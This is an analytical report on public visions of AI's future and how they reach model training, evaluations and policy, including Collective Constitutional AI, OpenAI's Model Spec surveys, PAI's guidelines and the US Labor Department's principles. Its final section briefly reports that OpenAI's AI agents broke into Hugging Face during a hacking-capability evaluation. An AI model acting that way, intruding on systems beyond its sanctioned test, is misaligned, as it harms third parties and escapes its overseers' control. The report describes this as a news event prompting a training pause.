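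A signal counts as present if its likelihood is above zero. This makes it hard for a company to ignore an unlikely but serious harm. However, a general-purpose chatbot could plausibly show nearly all 28 signals, and so could its main competitor. Readers could then tell almost nothing from the number of signals about which was better for workers, and would have to rely on the written explanations.

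Partnership on AI also strongly opposes subtracting the risks from the opportunities to find a "net benefit", because the people who gain are often not the people who lose. If a system makes managers prouder of their work but injures more of the staff they supervise, the company still has to deal with the injuries. PAI gives more weight to the group with less power. If a company cannot mitigate a risk, PAI considers that a strong argument for changing the company's plans, but it leaves the decision to the company.

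Some questions have numerical thresholds. For example, PAI considers it significant if a system eliminates more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final output. Suppose a medical secretary spends 30% of her week typing letters, and new software does all of it. An assessor who thinks the letters make up 8% of her job's importance will record no significant loss, while one who thinks they make up 12% will record a risk. It makes sense to ask the secretary, who may have a better idea of the right figure than either assessor.

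PAI leaves several of the most important judgements open:

- **Severity.** Companies should commit to disclosing severe risks, but each one sets its own threshold and explains whom it consulted. PAI's examples include systems with an expected return of more than ten times the investment, or more than $1 million spent on computing and data for training. It says these figures are only illustrations.
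- **Benefits to consumers.** PAI calls it a political question how large these must be to justify job losses, but suggests calculating the consumer gain for each job lost. It cites an analysis of American tyre tariffs that cost consumers about $900,000 for each job saved.
- **The final decision.** The assessment is meant to prepare people for discussion with everyone affected, and does not prescribe whether to release or use the system.

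Leaving these judgements to companies may have made the Guidelines easier to adopt. It also means two companies could assess identical systems, follow every instruction, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to tell the public.

In July 2026 Partnership on AI said it would use the results of its workshop to update the Guidelines. Web and news searches found only the first version, from June 2023. The update may have to revisit the definition of shared prosperity as well as the list of signals, because the definition counts only the availability and quality of jobs, and the workshop's support for wealth taxes and universal services does not fit easily into it.

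### Aims without measures, and measures without a verdict

The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are much more general. Five principles describe trustworthy AI, and five recommendations concern what governments should do. The first principle covers inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and mentions reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities. Like the Forum's "shared economic prosperity", it does not specify whose income should grow, by how much or by when.

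As with the OECD's top-ten lists, general wording makes the principles easier to agree on, and countries outside the OECD have endorsed them too. Campaigners can quote the principles when they ask a minister for evidence, but they have to supply their own measure.

IEEE 7010, a recommended practice that the engineering association IEEE published in 2020, supplies measures to help organisations assess how AI systems affect human well-being, in areas such as health, work, community, the environment and satisfaction with life. An organisation consults users and other affected people, chooses suitable indicators, collects data, uses the results to improve the system, and then repeats the process. Some indicators are objective, and others record how people say they feel.

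This could be very useful to a company that sells scheduling software to shops. The company might discover that shop staff were sleeping badly because their shifts kept changing at short notice, which its sales figures would not show. But if customers spent less time in queues and staff slept worse, the indicators alone would not settle whether the software had improved well-being overall. IEEE 7010 is also better suited to measuring the effects of one system on people the organisation can survey. It would be hard to use it to find workers who lost their jobs because the software helped a competing shop.

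### When the average rises and the median falls

Even a single, precise value such as income can lead to opposite verdicts. In an invented economy of five people, introducing AI raises average income by 10% but lowers the median, the income of the person in the middle, by 2%.

| Person | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $19,000 |
| B | $30,000 | $29,000 |
| C | $40,000 | $39,200 |
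| D | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| E | $110,000 | $137,800 |
| Average | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Median | $40,000 | $39,200 |

A minister could claim success after promising growth, but not after promising to make the typical person richer. If the test were a minimum income of $18,000, the economy would pass both before and after, even though the two poorest people had become poorer.

Labour's share of income gives another answer. If A to D live on wages and E on investments, that share falls from 56% to about 50%. It falls much further in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years* (The National, 2026) puts the American economy of 2030 at $44.4 trillion in that scenario. Workers would receive 45.2% of that, or about $20.1 trillion. At today's share, they would earn the same amount from a $33.4 trillion economy, which is somewhat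 larger than the present one, so workers as a group could earn more while their share fell sharply. PAI's indicator for a single company has the same weakness. If revenue rises from $10 million to $12 million and pay from $6 million to $6.6 million, workers earn 10% more, but their share of revenue falls from 60% to 55%, which PAI would treat as a very strong sign of harm.

The median isn't always the best choice either. If C had received $44,000 and A and B had each lost $5,000, the median would have risen by 10% while the poorest people became much poorer. Income figures also leave out hours of work, and C might be happy to earn 2% less for a four-day week.

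In the original example, A, B and C lose $2,800 between them and E gains $27,800, so transferring about a tenth of E's gain to A, B and C would leave nobody worse off. Economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, but it matters a great deal to A whether they actually do. An organisation that uses average income as its indicator should at least report whether any such transfer has been made.

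A body could publish several indicators together, such as median income, the income of the poorest fifth and average working hours. It would need to choose them before the results were available. Otherwise a company or government could pick whichever indicator had improved and say that this was what it had meant by shared prosperity.

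## How visions reach model training, evaluation and research

To train a chatbot, an AI company needs written rules for how the chatbot should respond, or examples of better and worse answers. It cannot train the chatbot on median income, which a government can use to judge its policies. Public exercises can supply rules for training and questions for evaluations, which test how a model behaves. A vision of the future can also influence AI less directly, by giving a funder a reason to pay for research.

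### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI. A model writes two responses to a prompt, judges which one better follows a written principle, and learns from many such judgements. The full list of principles is the model's constitution. A small group of developers chose the principles for Claude, and in 2023 Anthropic and CIP tested whether the public could choose them instead.

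Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company to have a say in AI's rules. They aimed to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

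The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They ranked these by a bridging score, calculated by multiplying the agreement rates in two opinion groups. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top of the public ranking until they had 95 ideas there too, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two documents were similar in length. This meant that the public would have had fewer rules if Anthropic's constitution had been shorter.

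Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the experiment a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The warning is only partly right. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.723, which required at least 72.3% agreement in each group, so 30% of the smaller group could have kept a statement out by withholding their agreement. But a minority spread across both groups had no such protection. If a rule harmed one person in ten in each group, and only those people objected, it would still score 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9).

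### What the public constitution changed

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

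| Measure | Model with the public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Rating for helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Rating for harm | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias in nine areas | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The two ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. A gap of 22 points means people would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. The paper calls the harm rating "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model the raters found safer, though the difference was small.

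The clearest change was a fall in social bias, a model's tendency to rely on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. The fall was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy summary, concludes that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design. The disability result supports this, but the researchers did not train a third model on another new constitution, so any list that put more weight on impartiality might have produced some of the improvement, regardless of who wrote it.

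The models also differed in which questions they would answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The model with the public constitution more often declined to give political opinions, so its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of each American political group.

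Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also identified. The public's model tended to agree with its principles when the researchers quoted them, but a model can agree with a rule and then break it. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, the public constitution requires both the most friendly response and one that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". If a user asks for an opinion on a bad novel, the model can't always provide both, and participants didn't vote on which should take priority.

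### OpenAI's survey on its own rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. Before surveying the public about these rules, it funded 10 outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop methods for democratic input to AI, according to its *Collective Alignment*. The teams worked on problems such as recruiting people across the digital divide and producing a coherent result from diverse views. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) then reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the document.

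A larger effort followed in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed sensitive prompts, ranking four possible responses to each and giving their reasons (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Participants ranked responses and did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document, then compared the two sets of rankings. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. But OpenAI had previously trained this model on data related to human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the wording of the Model Spec. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

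OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. A reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement with participants. Separately, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read the answers of a million people.

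LLMBase, a company that sells access to AI models, summarised the results in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). According to this summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI turned this down because it could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale. Many participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change.

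OpenAI had a good reason to be careful about tailored political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who approves of a persuasive letter to one voter may object to ten million such letters. But a company can nearly always find a consideration that participants overlooked. OpenAI could have explained its concern and asked participants to rank the responses again, but it did not check even its final proposals with them.

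### Criteria written by the public

In January 2026 OpenAI published a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from the same participants to study why people preferred some responses to others. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt.

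The researchers score a response with the full version by adding up the points for each criterion it satisfies. A criterion is worth its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it is worth 12 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10, and that nobody else saw, is worth 10 points. This weighting protects unusual concerns, but it also gives one person's odd idea a lot of influence.

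Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, who ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the scores are a weak guide to what any one person wants. The scores were better at predicting this group's combined ranking, matching about three-quarters of its comparisons.

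The researchers also scored five models from the GPT-5 family, which generally satisfied at least two of the four criteria in the short version. A version of GPT-5 that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and describe CoVal as mainly a tool for diagnosis and research. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score might produce long answers that address each criterion superficially.

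### From a concern to a test

An early version of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues website showed an example of a question about what people wanted to be true of the future. In the example, a young man in Morocco replied that companies should stop implanting beliefs in people's minds to serve their own interests. An evaluator could ask a chatbot to compare its developer's products with a competitor's and check whether it favours the developer's. That would test only part of what he wanted, because companies can also influence people through advertising or by choosing which facts to publish.

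Weval, the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) platform for writing such tests, lets people without technical training, such as doctors and campaigners, set the questions. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and local organisations tested chatbots on practical questions for voters. CIP reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. In India, the organisation SimPPL used Weval to test advice on reproductive and maternal health in three languages, and 20 medical professionals reviewed the questions.

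It makes sense for doctors to decide whether medical advice is correct. The public can help more to decide which subjects to test and how to weigh a chatbot's accuracy against its warmth or brevity. A developer should therefore not treat a good score on a test written by experts as proof that the public approves of its model.

CIP also uses the dialogues to test "digital twins", AI systems that simulate how particular groups of people would respond. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, describes tests that compare a model's predictions with the answers that people in those groups gave. The method could expose a company that claims to know what Kenyan women want without asking any. But very few of CIP's participants live in rural areas, so a model could score well and still be wrong about most rural people.

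### Who used the dialogues

CIP reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from Global Dialogues to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". It does not name any test that they changed. A general web search found no confirmation from the five organisations, so CIP is currently the only source for the claim.

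The Collective Intelligence Project calls these users "partners", but its 2025 list of organisational partners includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI and omits Meta and Cohere. The claim could still be true, since the data are public and a company could use them without a formal partnership.

Other connections make the claim more plausible but don't confirm it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, announced Global Dialogues at the Paris summit in 2025 and judged CIP's competition for uses of the data. CIP's director, Divya Siddarth, used to lead work on AI and democracy at the British institute. CIP also lists a joint study with the institute on chatbots and political knowledge, but this is not evidence that the institute changed its tests because of the dialogues.

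The best confirmation from a company concerns earlier work. At an event described in OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025), the host, an OpenAI employee, said the company had collaborated with CIP on democratic inputs. This statement does not show that OpenAI changed a model in response to Global Dialogues.

A user could settle the matter in a few sentences by naming the finding, the test question it led to, and what the developer did after seeing the results. CIP also says that its evaluations influenced model tuning and release decisions in 2025. This would matter more than influencing someone's agenda, but the claim needs the same details.

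### Paying for positive futures

The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes a programme with an explicitly long-term purpose. FLI hopes positive stories will help steer technology towards a better world, and cites *Star Trek* as an example of fiction that led to real innovation.

The programme has five parts. In 2022 it held the worldbuilding contest and a competition for scripts set in a positive future, with themes such as peace, racial equity and climate change. A podcast explored the worlds entrants built. In February 2024 participants in a hackathon with Foresight examined scenarios in which AI transforms society in the near term, and evaluated institutions that could help people develop AI safely. A course in February 2025 taught people to use worldbuilding and backcasting to create their own scenarios for 2035.

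Four of the five parts therefore produce visions, present them, or teach people how to make more. The hackathon came closest to research, but the programme's description includes no findings from it and no amounts of money for any of the projects. Changing the stories people tell influences technology much less directly than paying someone to solve a problem that stands in the way of one of those futures, though Future of Life Institute staff may reasonably think it is worthwhile in itself.

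FLI already has material for a more direct approach. A funder could ask researchers whether anyone could build the tests in To Light that reveal an AI system's predictions, and how to tell an honest prediction from one meant to get the system released. Meraki raises the question of how an agency could stay independent of the AI system it checks. Researchers could make progress on either problem even if the rest of those worlds never came about.

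FLI also helps fund CIP, so it supports both an organisation that collects public views and projects that encourage individuals to imagine the future. CIP does not specify what FLI's contribution paid for.

### Who had the final say

In each of the exercises on model behaviour, members of the public or outside experts provided the input, but other people decided how to use it.

| Exercise | What outsiders supplied | Who turned it into rules or tests | Who could decide to use the result in a product |
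|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes | Researchers from Anthropic and CIP | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Rankings and reasons | OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| CoVal | Criteria and ratings | OpenAI's researchers, with help from language models | OpenAI |
| Weval | Questions and criteria from experts and civil society | CIP and its partners | Each developer or government |

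The participants in Collective Constitutional AI had the most binding influence. Once the researchers had set the cut-off, they trained the model on every idea that met it, including any they disliked. But this was an experiment that didn't affect any product. OpenAI's survey concerned a document that applies to its products, and the company kept the right to reject any proposal. It also said it was less likely to adopt proposed changes to the rules with the most authority.

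According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone who works at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several parts of the company approve the final version. Public feedback is one input, along with internal testing, changes in safety policy and new products. OpenAI could give the public a stronger role by promising either to adopt any proposal with enough support across groups or to publish its reasons for refusing.

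### Today's chatbot or the long-term future

Nearly all the public input into training was about how a chatbot should answer people now. Anthropic and CIP told participants they were helping to write rules for a chatbot. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe model behaviour zero to three months ahead, so even scenarios for 2030 are well beyond the period it covers.

Basic income shows the difference. CIP asked people to choose between guaranteed jobs and a guaranteed income, whereas one CoVal prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Under the four criteria in the short version, an answer should give evidence from real trials, present arguments on both sides and discuss incentives to work, without suggesting that poorer people are lazy. A chatbot could satisfy all four and be equally useful to voters who want a basic income and voters who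 oppose it.

AI companies probably should not train models to promote a particular vision of the future. OpenAI argues that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If it trained them to decide which instructions were good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone who used them. CIP participants who preferred guaranteed jobs may have a claim on their governments, but that does not entitle them to a chatbot that argues for guaranteed jobs.

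Many wishes about the future also don't fit the format of a constitution. The moderators of Collective Constitutional AI rejected the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model a way to report it. Most participants in CIP's first dialogue wanted to prevent a single actor from dominating AI, but a constitution can't do this because its instructions ("Choose the response that...") only guide the model's responses.

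Rules for today's chatbots can still affect the long term. In 2025 results from CIP, 47% of participants said talking to chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs. If that effect is real and lasts for decades, a rule about presenting both sides of an argument could influence how countries make decisions.

Developers can also turn part of a long-term aim into a rule for a model. For example, they could train it not to help anyone take power illegally, then test it with a request from a supposed official who wants to cancel an election. The public could help decide harder cases, such as whether the model should help a company write 10,000 different letters opposing a new competition law.

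## How visions reach public policy and company practice

It is much harder to tell whether a vision changed a law, a ministry's guidance or a company's treatment of its workers than whether a rule changed a chatbot. Researchers can train a chatbot with and without the rule and compare the two versions, but they can't observe what a government or company would have done without the vision. Many other people are also usually pressing for similar changes at the same time.

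### Four tests of influence

Organisers who claim influence often rely on one piece of evidence, such as a citation or a similar phrase. A claim is more convincing if it passes four tests:

- Timing: the vision or recommendation came before the decision.
- Resemblance: the decision contains the same ideas, preferably ones that few other people were proposing.
- Acknowledgement: the person or organisation that made the decision credits the exercise. The organisers' own claim does not count.
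- Difference: the decision would probably have been different without the exercise.

Influence normally means making a difference to the outcome, and the other tests mainly provide evidence of that difference. Suppose a workshop recommends in March that a city give bus drivers six months' notice before it automates a route. The council passes that rule in May and thanks the workshop in a press release. If officials had already drafted the rule in January, the workshop may have made it easier for councillors to defend but changed nothing else. A body can also have influence without receiving credit, as when a minister takes an idea from a confidential meeting and presents it as her own.

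### The Department of Labor's north star

The Partnership on AI (PAI) says in its account of the July 2026 workshop that the US Department of Labor used PAI's Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity as "a north star" in 2024. If so, a tool PAI derived from a vision of widely shared benefits guided the department responsible for American workers' rights.

The timing is consistent with the claim, since PAI published the Guidelines in June 2023, almost a year before the department released its principles in May 2024. President Biden had directed the department to write them in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The department added best practices for applying the principles in October 2024.

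PAI and the department give companies much of the same advice. Both ask them to assess how AI will affect workers, involve those workers early, avoid unpredictable schedules, and ensure decent conditions for people who prepare training data. But the department sometimes asks for less. PAI treats a fall in workers' share of a company's revenue as a very strong sign of harm, whereas the department says only that employers who profit from AI "can consider" sharing the gains, for instance through higher wages or shorter hours without loss of pay. The department is firmer on labour law, and tells employers not to use automated systems to detect union organising.

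The US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* uses "North Star" as a label for the department's first principle, that workers should have genuine input into AI systems from design to oversight. The document does not name PAI's Guidelines, but one link in the part on improving job quality leads to a 2022 PAI paper on that subject.

The US Department of Labor's announcement of the principles, *Biden-Harris administration announces groundbreaking AI principles for worker well-being* (2024), credits the executive order and doesn't mention PAI. A later release, *Acting Secretary Su unveils Artificial Intelligence Best Practices to improve job quality* (2024), quotes PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, as saying that the best practices "build on our Shared Prosperity Guidelines". The department published her comment alongside others from unions and Microsoft, but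 none of them is the department's own account of where its ideas came from.

A document of this kind would almost certainly have appeared without PAI, because the president had ordered one. The department also consulted workers, unions, researchers, employers and developers, and held public listening sessions. According to Manufacturing Dive, the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union said it had "contributed to the considerations" behind the principles. PAI may well have improved particular passages, but only the department's drafts and correspondence could show which ones. Based on the published evidence, PAI's work was probably one of several sources.

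### After the change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and issued a new one days later to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a law firm's note to employers, reports that these actions led the department to remove the best practices and the principles from its website. Law360, a legal news service, dates the withdrawal to the same week as the new order, about three months after the full document was published.

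The removal did not change employers' legal duties, because the guidance had never created any. The department had told employers that they could commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices. Federal laws on wages and discrimination still applied to AI. However, workers lost an official text that they could quote to an employer. In *Trump's rollback of AI guardrails leaves US workers at real risk*, Josh Boxerman of the National Employment Law Project complains that the new approach leaves out civil rights, job quality and the impact on workers.

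A new government can delete guidance like this as quickly as the last one issued it. Some other forms of uptake are harder to reverse. Unions and private employers, for example, had begun to negotiate limits on AI in their contracts, which a new president cannot simply delete. Cooley also expected states to fill the gap, and pointed to a Colorado law that would require employers to assess high-risk AI systems every year. But that law is about discrimination, so an employer could comply fully without finding out whether AI had lowered anyone's wages.

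### What moved with Stuart Russell

People can take ideas from one organisation to another without leaving a citation. Stuart Russell helped launch the World Economic Forum's exercise on AI and work in 2020, and organised its first workshop with Caroline Jeanmaire, a colleague at CHAI. In April 2023 the OECD named him a co-chair of its new Expert Group on AI Futures at a public event where he gave a keynote.

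The clearest sign of influence is that a tenfold growth of the world economy appears in both the Forum's first vision and the OECD's 2024 account of AI's benefits. In his keynote, summarised in OECD (2023), Russell predicted growth of that size from general-purpose AI and put its present value at $13.5 quadrillion. He is a likely source for the OECD's figure, although OECD staff could have found the estimate elsewhere.

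His policy ideas had mixed success. He warned about AI systems with wrongly specified objectives, and the OECD's priority on safety research covers misaligned objectives. He proposed building systems that treat human preferences as uncertain and therefore let people switch them off. He also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that an AI system would have to be shown to be safe before people could use it, much as governments require for aircraft and nuclear power. Neither proposal is a heading among the OECD's ten policy priorities.

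The OECD's results also included little on the Forum's main subject, how people would live if machines did most of their work, and the ten risks did not include job displacement. Russell had spent well over a year exploring that subject with the Forum, so one might expect more on it if he had controlled the agenda.

Even the ideas that match could have other explanations. At the April event, OECD staff said they were already collecting expert opinion on AI's milestones, risks, benefits and solutions, so Russell probably did not supply the structure of the lists. The group had more than 50 members, and many AI researchers worry about misaligned objectives, so someone else could have raised that concern. Finlay spoke at the same event about the people in poorer countries who label training data, so PAI's ideas could also have reached the OECD that way.

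Michael Schönstein, another co-chair, led strategic foresight at Germany's labour ministry. When the organisers presented a future in which governments and companies use AI to optimise almost everything, he called it a sign of massive policy failure because machines had displaced human judgement and values. He was well placed to raise such concerns within the German government. A researcher would need drafts recording who proposed each item to show that he or Russell had changed a decision, but most of the group's published summaries deliberately omit names.

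### Tracing general and unusual ideas

A law's resemblance to one of the OECD's priorities is weak evidence that legislators used the OECD's list. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on AI developers, much as the list recommends. But Dragoș Tudorache, who chaired a European Parliament committee on AI, described those planned duties at the April 2023 event, 19 months before the OECD published its list. The legislators therefore could not have taken the duties from the list, though the OECD's experts could have learned from the legislators.

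The OECD's influence is less clear in New York. According to Cooley, the state's governor had proposed by February 2025 that companies reporting layoffs to the state should say whether AI was involved. The proposal came after the OECD published its list and loosely fits the priority of preparing workers for disruption, but voters' fear of losing their jobs could easily have prompted it without the OECD.

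Some ideas from the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest would be easier to trace because they are unusual. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a researcher starts with a 20% probability that an exercise influenced a particular law. The table shows how much that probability would rise if the law contained either of two clauses.

| Clause | Chance of appearing if the exercise influenced the law | Chance of appearing if it did not | Probability of influence once the clause is found |
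|---|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety research | 90% | 60% | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 27% |
| A test of what an AI system predicts will happen after its release, as in To Light | 30% | 1% | 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.008) = 88% |

The research clause barely changes the estimate because legislators might easily have thought of it themselves. Governments can accept general recommendations more easily, but organisers then find it harder to show that the recommendations made a difference.

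A citation in a budget or the official notes to a bill would be much stronger evidence for either kind of idea than the OECD's own use of its expert group's scenarios.

### Why Access Now left PAI

Outsiders rarely see how a company makes decisions, but members of a partnership may see a little more. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, spent about a year in PAI before resigning in 2020. Its *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* shows that it joined with reservations. It hoped to help establish evidence-based practices, but thought ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards alongside them.

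In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had seen no evidence of PAI changing "the attitude of member companies" or getting them to consult civil society systematically. It said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that members' views differed so much that PAI's publications were not useful for Access Now's own priorities. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and recognised that PAI would not support one.

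The dispute over facial recognition makes the letter harder to interpret. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) names Amazon and Microsoft, both PAI members, among the world's best-known sellers of the technology. A campaign group that wants companies to stop selling a product may consider dialogue a failure even if the companies have changed in smaller ways. But Access Now had attended PAI's meetings, so it had a better chance than most outsiders to notice such changes.

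Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that some companies had already made incremental choices because of their involvement in PAI. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw, but a company can enter a challenge without changing its products. She also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved, so outsiders could not check whether they had changed.

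Her point about time was reasonable in 2020. It also implied that PAI should later be able to name companies and describe what they had done differently.

### What members did with PAI's advice

Finlay, who now leads the Partnership on AI (PAI), told the MacArthur Foundation that its work is "driving changes in practices across industry". The best evidence for this concerns data enrichment workers, who label, clean and check the data that companies use to train AI. PAI published a paper on how companies could improve these workers' conditions, and a year later PAI described DeepMind's effort to apply the paper's recommendations.

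The Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* reports that DeepMind would use vendors only in regions where workers receive cash rather than gift cards or vouchers. DeepMind also added a stage to its reviews to check whether a project involved research participants or data enrichment workers. Some researchers worried about the cost and extra time, according to the Partnership on AI. The Partnership's *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind* reports that the company still adopted the recommendations throughout the organisation.

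DeepMind seems to confirm PAI's account. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (2023), an OECD catalogue entry apparently written by DeepMind, presents the work as following PAI's paper. DeepMind might have written some guidelines anyway, because it already reviewed projects that involved human data and its researchers were looking for ways to share good practice. But PAI probably influenced what the guidelines contained and when DeepMind introduced them.

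This is a better answer to Access Now than the deepfake challenge was, but the change is modest compared with PAI's vision of a more just and prosperous world, since a rule about cash does not by itself raise anyone's pay. DeepMind was a founding member of PAI, so its cooperation may not be typical.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) has published many more case studies about synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound created or altered with AI. It launched a voluntary framework for synthetic media in February 2023. A year later, the framework's ten launch partners, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, published accounts of how they had applied it, according to PAI's *PAI celebrates 1 year anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*.

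*From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) reports that the BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, and told viewers this in the narration and captions. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, considered using AI to conceal a news source's identity but decided against it, partly because audiences were not yet familiar enough with synthetic media. Both decisions were difficult and both are defensible, but when a framework is compatible with opposite choices, it is hard to tell whether it caused either of them.

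Other accounts give different causes. According to the titles of two case studies published by the Partnership on AI (PAI), Meta's new approach to labelling came from user feedback, and Google based its approach on its own research. Adobe used the C2PA technical standard to record how its AI tools had created or changed an image. Bumble and TikTok wanted more makers of AI tools to adopt such standards. A company that wants its labels to work with other companies' products has a good reason to follow a shared standard whether or not PAI recommends it.

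The case studies probably also overstate the framework's effect, because supporters wrote them and a company that had signed up but changed nothing would have had little reason to contribute. PAI's own staff acknowledge some of these problems. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) conclude that voluntary commitments alone will not guarantee that companies document their hardest decisions. By 2025, 18 organisations had contributed case studies, which *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) calls a "limited sample".

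PAI could learn more by comparing supporters with similar companies that never signed the framework. If 12 of 15 supporters label AI-generated images but only 4 of 15 other companies do, and the two groups were alike before 2023, the framework may have helped. If 11 of the other companies also label them, the framework probably made little difference.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) makes less detailed claims about public bodies. Its annual report for 2025 notes that NIST, the American standards agency, cited one of PAI's studies, and links to an article called "Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice". The citation shows that somebody at NIST knew of the study, but not that the agency changed its advice because of it. The report also says that 53% of PAI's revenue comes from companies. That gives PAI a reason to present its corporate members favourably, though it does not make the DeepMind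 account untrue.

The table applies the four tests to the main cases.

| Possible influence | Timing | Resemblance | Acknowledgement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAI's Guidelines on the Department of Labor's principles | Yes | Partly | Only in a quotation from PAI's chief executive | Probably small |
| Russell's ideas on the OECD's 2024 lists | Yes | One estimate and one concern | Not established | Not established |
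| The OECD's 2024 priorities on the AI Act's duties for developers | No | Yes | Impossible, given the dates | None |
| PAI's paper on DeepMind's rules for data enrichment work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, at least in the details |
| PAI's framework on its supporters' treatment of synthetic media | Not clear in every case | Yes | Partly, with other causes also named | Unclear |

### Visions and incidents

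OpenAI, also a PAI partner, changed its practice for a different reason. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face".

The link between cause and decision is more plausible here than in most of the table's cases. The break-in came first, the pause affected the company's most advanced systems, and a company facing commercial competition is unlikely to interrupt valuable training without a strong reason. But the break-in may not have been the only reason. Reuters reported the same August that OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, so the company might have slowed down anyway.

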